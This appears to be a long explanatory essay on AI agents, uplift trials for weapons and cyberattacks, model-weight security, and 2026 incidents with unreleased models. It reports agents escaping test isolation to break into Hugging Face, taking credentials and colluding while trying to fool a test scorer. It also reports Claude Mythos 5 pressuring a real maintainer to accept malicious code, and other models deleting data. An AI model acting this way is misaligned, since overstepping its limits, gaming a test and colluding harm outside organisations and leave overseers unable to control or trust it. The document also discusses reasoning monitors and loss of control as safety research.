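Anyone with access to a question-answering model can turn it into an agent without changing the model. A short program, called a scaffold, sends the model a goal, a list of available commands and a record of what has happened so far, and prompts it for the next command. The program runs that command, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again.

Suppose a program tries to repair a website by repeatedly asking a model what to do next and carrying out the answer. The model suggests reading the error log, so the program fetches the log and shows it to the model. The model then suggests changing one line of code, and the program changes it and reports that a different page has stopped working. After forty rounds, the website works. The model and the program together have pursued a goal, even though the model only answered the same question forty times.

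Agency therefore belongs to the whole system, not just the model, as it did with Carlsmith's automated chief executive. A developer who tests a model only as a chatbot has not tested what it will do when someone else runs it in a loop. The loop can also make an agent safer, because it is ordinary code that people can read and restrict, as Bengio and colleagues propose to do.

A loop is easy to write, but it doesn't make the model competent. If a project has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any failure ruins it, the project will succeed only 36% of the time. Raising the chance for each step to 99% raises the total to 82%. A model that still fails at 5% of steps but notices and repairs half of its mistakes will succeed 60% of the time. A small improvement in the model can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, with no change to the loop.

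Agents also cost more to run because they call the model many times. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends in hardware and efficiency continue. At that rate, a project that needs 1,000 answers would cost about as much in five years as one answer costs today.

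A tool could recommend the loop, just as Scientist AI's most accurate advice on curing a disease might be to build an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason to expect this: the best plan makes good use of everything the tool's owner has, including the tool, which may be more effective than the owner's money or influence.

### Answers as actions

An oracle that answers one question and keeps no memory of it has a single chance to affect the world. But people who consult an adviser often come back, describe what happened and ask what to do next. The system then learns from each new question what its last answer achieved. In the usual mathematical model, an agent receives observations and takes actions, and the actions can be text. An oracle that people keep consulting fits this model even if it has no tools, because the questions are its observations and the answers are its actions.

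Fitting the model doesn't give the oracle a goal, however. A doctor might describe a patient to an AI system every morning and ask which treatment to give. One system might treat each morning's question separately and name the treatment most likely to help. Another, rewarded during training when patients recovered within a month, could exaggerate a danger because frightened patients are more likely to take their pills. Both systems have the same reach and produce only text, but the second chooses its words for their later effects.

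An oracle can therefore steer events through conversation. Whether it does depends on its training, as with the forecaster that could start a bank run. A human user also slows the system down and can stop asking it questions, but this protection is lost once a scaffold takes the user's place.

### From chatbots to long projects

Events since 2012 have mostly gone the way these arguments predicted. OpenAI opened access to its GPT-3 language model in June 2020, and within weeks someone had connected it to a computer's command line to try to make it act by itself. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, at first seemed to support the tool side, because hundreds of millions of people came to use a system that only answered them. But in spring 2023 hobbyists were running AutoGPT, a program that ran the GPT-4 model in a loop. It attracted enormous interest but often repeated itself or lost track of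 its task.

Developers then began to train models for this kind of work. For example, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3, released in April 2025, when to search the web or run code.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This *time horizon* measures difficulty by the time people need, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon at about 110 minutes for models such as o3 and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person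 about a working week, and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary employment. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also says Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents. One example in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours.

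It is hard to say how much of this progress came from better models, from training them to act, or from better scaffolds. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a scaffold for each model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, so a time horizon describes the model and scaffold together. METR's original study attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. That suggests the model matters a great deal, which fits AutoGPT's early failures. But a model could become more reliable either by learning more from text or by practising long tasks.

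The Remote Labor Index has the same limitation. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, more than double the previous version's score, but the comparison doesn't show which change caused the increase. Researchers could find out by testing a model before and after its agentic training in the same scaffold, then repeating the test in a different one.

### How much agents can do alone

Measurements of AI time horizons are less precise than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a plausible systematic error could make any one horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, so a reported 40 hours might be anything from 17 to 92. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long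 are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The growth since o3 has been above that range, so it probably reflects a real increase in ability.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolation from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. The extrapolation implied that the best models in September could handle 26.7-hour tasks at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

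Other tests found similar weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in the full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

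These results give companies good reasons to keep people in charge of important decisions for now, but they do not show that demand for agents is weak. Companies built and sold agents while the agents were still failing at most freelance projects, which suggests that commercial pressure is strong enough to make companies release agents well before they are reliable.

### Where tools have lasted

Even so, many systems have remained tools, such as the programs scientists use to predict protein structures and the translation software millions of people use. Making these programs more independent would often add cost and risk without improving their answers. Gwern's argument is about the most capable and valuable systems, so it can be right even if specialised tools remain common.

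People have also kept approval roles for reasons other than efficiency. Airliners still have pilots, although Gwern doubts that a human pilot clearly makes a flight safer. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that software makes alone. But people whose approval is required can end up giving it without really checking the decision. The US Air Force had trouble finding enough people to oversee its drones, and Gwern cites signs that operational pressure was pushing those overseers to do this.

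Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The history since 2012 is good evidence about that pressure, but poor evidence about what would happen if agents were restricted, because governments mostly left developers free to build them. Nobody knows how useful tools would have become if companies had spent as much on them as on agents, or how much people would have lost by waiting for approval.

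Such a restriction would be hard to enforce against people who run a downloaded model on their own machines, because a basic scaffold takes so little code. As with misuse, enforcement would be easier where a company runs the model itself.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises a different problem. If people restrict agents but keep improving tools that plan, anyone who later builds an agent could give it much better planning ability. The essay therefore considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, so that the first influential agents are weaker. This makes sense only if somebody will build powerful agents anyway. If a government restricted agents for ten years and then gave up, the agents built afterwards would be more capable, but researchers would have had ten more years to learn how to control them.

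## How much AI help adds to a person's power to cause mass harm

An AI system that is only a tool can still be dangerous, because someone who already wants to cause mass harm may need only answers. The danger depends on *uplift*, which is how much AI help increases a person's ability compared with other available means. An AI system that accurately explains a poison gives no uplift to someone who could have found the same explanation just as easily in a textbook.

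Researchers usually measure uplift by giving people the same task and letting some of them use AI as well as the internet. In 2024 RAND compared 15 teams planning a biological attack and found no significant difference between those with AI and those without. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students that year, and also found no statistically significant benefit from AI. Both studies used models now long out of date. Newer trials are larger, and one took place in a working laboratory.

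### Questions on a screen

The largest gains have been on tests that people take on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests. Some participants could use leading models from 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

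On questions about virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it scored 5.1%, and experts without it scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time. The researchers also assigned only some of the novices to the two groups at random.

AI alone often did better than the novices using it. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the models scored 49.2% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%. When novices using AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A wrong answer matters more in a laboratory than on a test, because it can waste weeks of work.

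AI made no clear difference on one long virology task where the researchers gave every participant the most important published paper. This suggests that part of the benefit in the other tests came from finding the right information. If so, an attacker who already has that information would gain less from AI.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also helps with physical work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

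The tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training, but nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

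The result is so uncertain because very few participants succeeded. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. For example, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. In an analysis they added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI likely gives a modest benefit, not a very large one.

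This applies to novices using models from mid-2025. The models have improved a great deal since then, and people have had more practice with them. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months, because a careful trial takes longer than the gap between commercial releases.

### Why a good answer can fail at the bench

Test scores had suggested that AI would help more. METR (2026) notes that o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, and most still failed.

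Some laboratory skills, such as judging whether cells look healthy and keeping a sample free of contamination, are hard to learn from text and easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Novices also have trouble recognising bad advice. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested their first materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have noticed these mistakes or asked a better question. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the models to analyse, so they may not have got all the help available.

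An attacker would face other obstacles that the trial removed. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the stages separately. An attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention, carry out the whole process, and then find a way to spread the result.

Modest AI help with every stage of an attack can raise the chance of success more than perfect help with one stage. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 50% chance of getting correct instructions, a 10% chance of getting suitable materials, a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 20% chance of carrying out an effective release. If the plot needs all four and the chances are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of success. Perfect instructions would double that to 0.2%, but multiplying all four chances by 1.4 would nearly quadruple it, to about 0.38%.

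The trial could also have underestimated the danger. A determined attacker could work for more than eight weeks, learn to use the models better, or connect them to automated laboratory equipment. GovAI says researchers do not yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

### Plans for four kinds of weapon

The largest trial of attack planning covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 people with limited knowledge of the relevant science. Some wrote a plan using only the internet, some wrote one with an unreleased AI model, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with its help. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

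The researchers, most of them at Amazon, counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. The table shows how the specialists rated the model's instructions and the plans people made with the model. For each estimated chance, it gives the lowest of the averages from different groups of ratings.

| Type of weapon | Instructions rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties | Material uplift? |
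|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 2.6% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | Not part of the task | No |

The chemical result shows why answer quality is a poor measure of uplift. Specialists often rated the model's instructions as expert-level, but the plans people made with its help were not enough better than plans made with only the internet to show much uplift. A company that tested only the model's answers could easily have concluded that the model was much more useful to an attacker than it was.

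Amazon changed the model's training and filters after the radiological result, and the model then passed a repeat of the test. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the chances in the table are specialists' guesses. "Mass casualties" meant at least 100 people. An attack of that size would be terrible but far smaller than a civilization-scale catastrophe.

### People who already have the skills

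Trials with novices may leave out the people who matter most. Someone with years of laboratory experience can spot a bad answer and may need help with only one or two difficult steps.

Developers have found clearer benefits for such people. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, biologists with PhD-level training did about twice as well on a virus reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In its 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that similar specialists planning for a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it. Even the best plans had flaws that kept them from being fully workable. These trials tested planning and knowledge, so they do not show how much AI helps an expert in the lab.

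AI can help skilled people improve real laboratory work. OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a common method for copying DNA. Over several rounds of experiments, the model suggested changes, analysed the results and suggested more. This was harmless work in a simple system, but the cycle of advice and results is much closer to how an expert would use AI than a single set of test questions.

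AI could add more risk by helping experts a little than by helping novices a lot. Suppose 10,000 novices and 20 experts would each attempt an attack. If each novice has a one-in-a-million chance of success, tripling that chance adds 0.02 expected successful attacks. If each expert has a 1% chance, raising it to 1.5% adds 0.1, which is five times as much. The real numbers are unknown, but a reassuring result for novices would not show that the overall risk is small. GovAI wants researchers to start designing trials with experts now because they will be harder to run than trials with novices.

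In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift for novices, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. That is a large increase in danger, but smaller than the increase in skill, presumably because attackers would still face the other obstacles.

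### Models that design molecules and genomes

Like language models, the specialised models that scientists use to propose molecules, proteins or genomes could help someone cause mass harm. They can be highly capable within their subject, but they do not plan projects or try to influence anybody, which makes them among the clearest examples of dangerous capability without agency.

In the best-known case, from 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company used a model that normally avoided molecules it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on the misuse of science, they changed its scoring to favour toxicity. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. Changing the scoring did not make the model any more of an agent.

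The researchers did not make any of the molecules. Some of the predictions may have been wrong, and some of the molecules may have been impossible to produce or use. Existing chemical weapons are deadly enough that an attacker may not need a new one. The experiment showed how easily a person could redirect a useful model, but did not measure how much that would help anyone carry out an attack.

Biology models have since moved from predicting what exists to designing new things. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using a model called Evo to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people, and Evo's developers had excluded from its training data viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. The work still shows that a model can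 design a whole working virus, at least a very small and well-studied one, when experts choose the starting point and test the results.

Building a biological design usually requires DNA, which many people order from specialist companies. Those companies can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. AI could weaken this check by designing a protein that does the same thing as a known toxin but has a different sequence. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in October 2025 that screening software had missed many such proteins. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team tested this only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous.

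General-purpose agents can now do some of this work too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that agents built on language models did better than the typical expert on tests of designing DNA fragments, evading screening and automating laboratory work, so a person might no longer need to know how to use the specialised software. Like the question-answering tests, these were done on a computer, and a design still has to work in a laboratory.

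### Breaking codes and breaking into computers

Computer attacks require nothing like laboratory work. If an AI system writes a working attack program, an attacker can run it immediately, so a good answer comes much closer to giving the attacker a real ability.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but their keys would have had to be twice as long to give the intended protection.

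Several copies of Claude did this work as agents in a closed test environment, where they read published research, ran calculations and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable before another found a way to use it. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

In a second project, Claude looked for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. It first gave up, concluding that progress was impossible, and later proposed switching to another target. The researcher kept telling it to look for something new and difficult. Claude then found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The new attack is still far too slow to use and does not break full AES. Claude did almost all of the technical work, but it relied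 on the researcher to set an ambitious goal and keep it working.

More serious discoveries followed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but did not disclose their methods or whether the models had worked as agents.

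Criminals and governments already use AI agents for ordinary cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a November assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Attackers had connected software meant for testing an organisation's defences to cheap AI models, and the resulting agents did much of the searching for ways in.

The NCSC said these agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They could find in minutes an old password that might have gone unnoticed for years. The uplift here comes mainly from making more attempts possible. If an attacker's chance of getting into any one organisation stays at 1%, trying 100 organisations instead of one raises the chance of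 at least one success to about 63%.

The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, and standard precautions would have stopped nearly everything the NCSC had seen. But that assessment is already slightly out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability". The warning came after two models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, in which the testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find.

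### Knowledge that outlasts the system

Shutting down Claude would not make HAWK secure again, because once someone has written down an attack, people can use it without the system that found it. A dangerous discovery is therefore a separate hazard from the system, and would exist even if the system had no goals and had never had access to the outside world.

Carlsmith's comparison with nuclear contamination does not quite fit this case. Neither contamination nor a discovery tries to spread, but people can copy a discovery very easily and cannot clean it up. Even knowing that a weakness exists can help an attacker, because it shows that searching for it is worth the expense. This is one reason for the two companies to keep quiet about how and when they made their discoveries.

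How long the danger lasts depends on how quickly people can remove the weakness. HAWK was only a candidate for a US standard, and no working system relied on it. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack (The Hacker News, 2026). Widely used cryptography takes much longer to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving their systems to newer methods, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Even after a method is replaced, an eavesdropper who recorded messages encrypted with it can still decrypt them.

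A design for a dangerous biological virus could be worse than a software vulnerability, which an update can fix. Vaccines and treatments can help, but people have to develop, test and distribute them.

This difference affects whether researchers should look for dangerous knowledge at all. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that the mathematical weaknesses had always existed, that other laboratories might find them, and that finding them early gives defenders time. This argument is persuasive when defenders have a replacement ready, but much less so for a new pathogen, because the search could create a danger that might otherwise not have existed for decades, and there may be no defence to prepare.

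### Help for defenders

The HAWK attack helped defenders, because it exposed the weakness before anyone used the scheme. AI is also helping people repair software already in use. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in a month.

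A stronger defence is to prove that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude sometimes had to repair the code first. Such proofs used to be extremely slow to produce. Experts spent about 20 person-years on a proof for the core of one small operating system.

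A proof covers only the property it states. One of Claude's proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It gives no protection against a larger input, a stolen password or an employee who opens a fraudulent email. But an attacker cannot bypass a correct proof just by running a better model, as they could with most other defences.

Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends partly on speed. A software company can use AI to find a flaw and publish a repair, but every customer then has to install it. Attackers can study the repair to find the flaw, then target any customer who has not installed it. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. In the longer term, defenders have some advantages, including access to their own code and the chance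 to test it before release.

Biological defence is harder to speed up. AI can help design vaccines and detect suspicious DNA orders, but a vaccine still has to go through trials and reach people. An attacker can also try to avoid screening by looking for a DNA supplier that doesn't do it. Better screening would therefore protect people most if governments required it of every supplier, including makers of the machines that let laboratories produce their own DNA.

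## Whether keeping a model undeployed contains the risk

Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses they disclosed in December while testing unreleased models. Refusing to release a worrying model keeps it away from criminals who would otherwise sign up as customers, but METR argued in January 2025 that other dangers remain. Testing a product just before it goes on sale makes sense for cars and toys, which mostly endanger their users. METR thought a powerful model was more like a dangerous pathogen, which researchers have to secure long before anyone uses it.

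METR described three ways a model could harm the public before release. Outsiders could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue unwanted goals while its developer was training or using it. The first two don't require the model to have any agency, because people supply the goals.

### Stealing the weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned, and anyone with access to the files can copy them. A thief with enough computers could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer couldn't cut off access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could also remove the model's safeguards and distribute the altered version widely.

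This is why METR considers training harder to reverse than release. A company that regrets offering a model to the public can withdraw the service and tell its own staff to stop using the model. But the weights are still on its computers, where someone could steal them years later. If the chance of theft were 3% a year, for example, it would be about 14% over five years. Deleting the weights would end that risk unless someone had already copied them, but it would also destroy something that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

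Even deleting a model would not remove the knowledge of how to train one like it. According to a RAND report, this knowledge is harder to protect than model weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

In a 2024 report, RAND set out a scale for judging how well a company protects its model weights. The report identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not attackers with greater resources.

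Anthropic's policy had a similar limit in late 2025. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but covered government hackers only if they used broad methods rather than new attacks designed for a particular target. A government that wanted a leading model would probably design an attack to get it. Anthropic expected to need stronger protection later.

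The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights up to December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed, and a careful thief wouldn't reveal it. The report also says that some developers had made no public commitments on security, and that some improvements, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

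A theft would do the most harm if the stolen model were far more capable than the models anyone can download. As those models catch up, the stolen one helps an attacker less.

### Misuse by employees

An employee may be able to misuse a model without stealing it. Companies sometimes have a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with access to that version could get help that no customer could. METR suggested that employees might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. Tests run after staff have started using the model come too late to prevent this.

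A company can record what its staff ask a model to do and have other people review the records. This works less well against senior managers, who may control the reviewers. In the worst case, a few people could secretly use a powerful model to help them seize power. METR gave no example of an employee causing serious harm by misusing a company's model, so this risk is supported only by argument so far.

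### Capability that outsiders cannot see

Companies often announce a model only when they release it, so the public may be exposed to a risk without knowing that the model exists. METR gives the example of a program that can make highly realistic pictures of any scene. If only the developer and a few malicious users know about the program, other people are easier to fool because they don't know to be more suspicious of photographs.

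METR accepted that secrecy gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they have never heard of. It wanted companies to disclose dangerous capabilities responsibly and let independent experts examine their precautions, but it did not ask them to announce every new ability immediately.

In July 2026 the public learned of an unreleased OpenAI model because it had attacked another company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, first disclosed a break-in by an AI agent without knowing which model was behind it. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release.

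### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, and that both ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but the isolation failed.

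The attack on Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with another research group, Redwood Research. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

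Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they also used accounts on four other services. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test, and were mostly trying to learn how to fool the program that scored it.

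Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including passwords and keys for internal systems. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype and paused some of its training. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and Alabama's attorney general had ordered OpenAI to hand over documents.

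### The UK test and Anthropic's incidents

A second case came to light on 28 July, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

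In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of noticing the problem and found no harm from them. The models had not escaped from isolation, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off filters against hacking. Mythos 5 also wasn't strictly undeployed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic already offered it to invited users for defensive security work.

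Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting this mistake would stop the model from attacking. They replayed the situation in a simulation and edited the model's notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Even after 16 edits, the model attacked in every replay. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays. Most of the other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling a model the limits of a test is therefore a poor substitute for enforcing them.

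Anthropic has reported four earlier incidents in which its models entered real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had intended the models to be isolated, but they were not. In one incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 copied user data from a real company and deleted records. The other two incidents involved an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

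Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious, which suggests that such cases are rare. But an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them.

### What undeployed models can do

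These incidents show that a model can damage outside systems before its developer releases it. Withholding a model from customers limits who can use it, but the systems it can reach depend on what its computer can connect to. The hypothetical coding agent described at the start is contained only as long as its test environment stays sealed.

Testing for a dangerous ability can also create the danger. To find the limits of a model's abilities, testers remove its safeguards, set it very hard tasks and let it work for a long time. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A model may therefore be more dangerous in a test than in the product customers use, although the product has far more users.

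Without such tests, developers would not know what their models can do, and METR wants tests to begin earlier, before widespread internal use. Testers can reduce the risk by making sure that a misbehaving model cannot reach outside systems to attack. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. However, the institute had allowed internet access to measure what a human attacker could achieve with the model's help, and isolating the model would make that harder to measure.

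The incidents are weak evidence about systems that only answer questions, because all the models involved were working as agents, with computers to operate and instructions to hack something. A protein-folding program or a chatbot without tools could not have done the same things. Keeping such a system unreleased protects people fairly well from anything it might do by itself, but not from a thief or an employee, who could use its answers or build an agent around it.

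The incidents also provide only limited evidence about power-seeking. Anthropic says its models never pursued anything beyond the exercises they had been given. OpenAI found that some of its agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and passwords for the group, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. But some of their training had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour, so this is not a clear example of power-seeking that arose without being trained.

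### Whether better precautions would be enough

The developers argue that they can correct these failures. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic thinks none of its four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been isolated as intended.

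Outside evidence partly supports them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* studied agents inside four AI companies. It found that the agents could plausibly start a small *rogue deployment*, meaning agents that run without the company's permission, but METR did not think they could keep one going against a serious effort to shut it down. The July incidents look like "deviation", the mildest grade of loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

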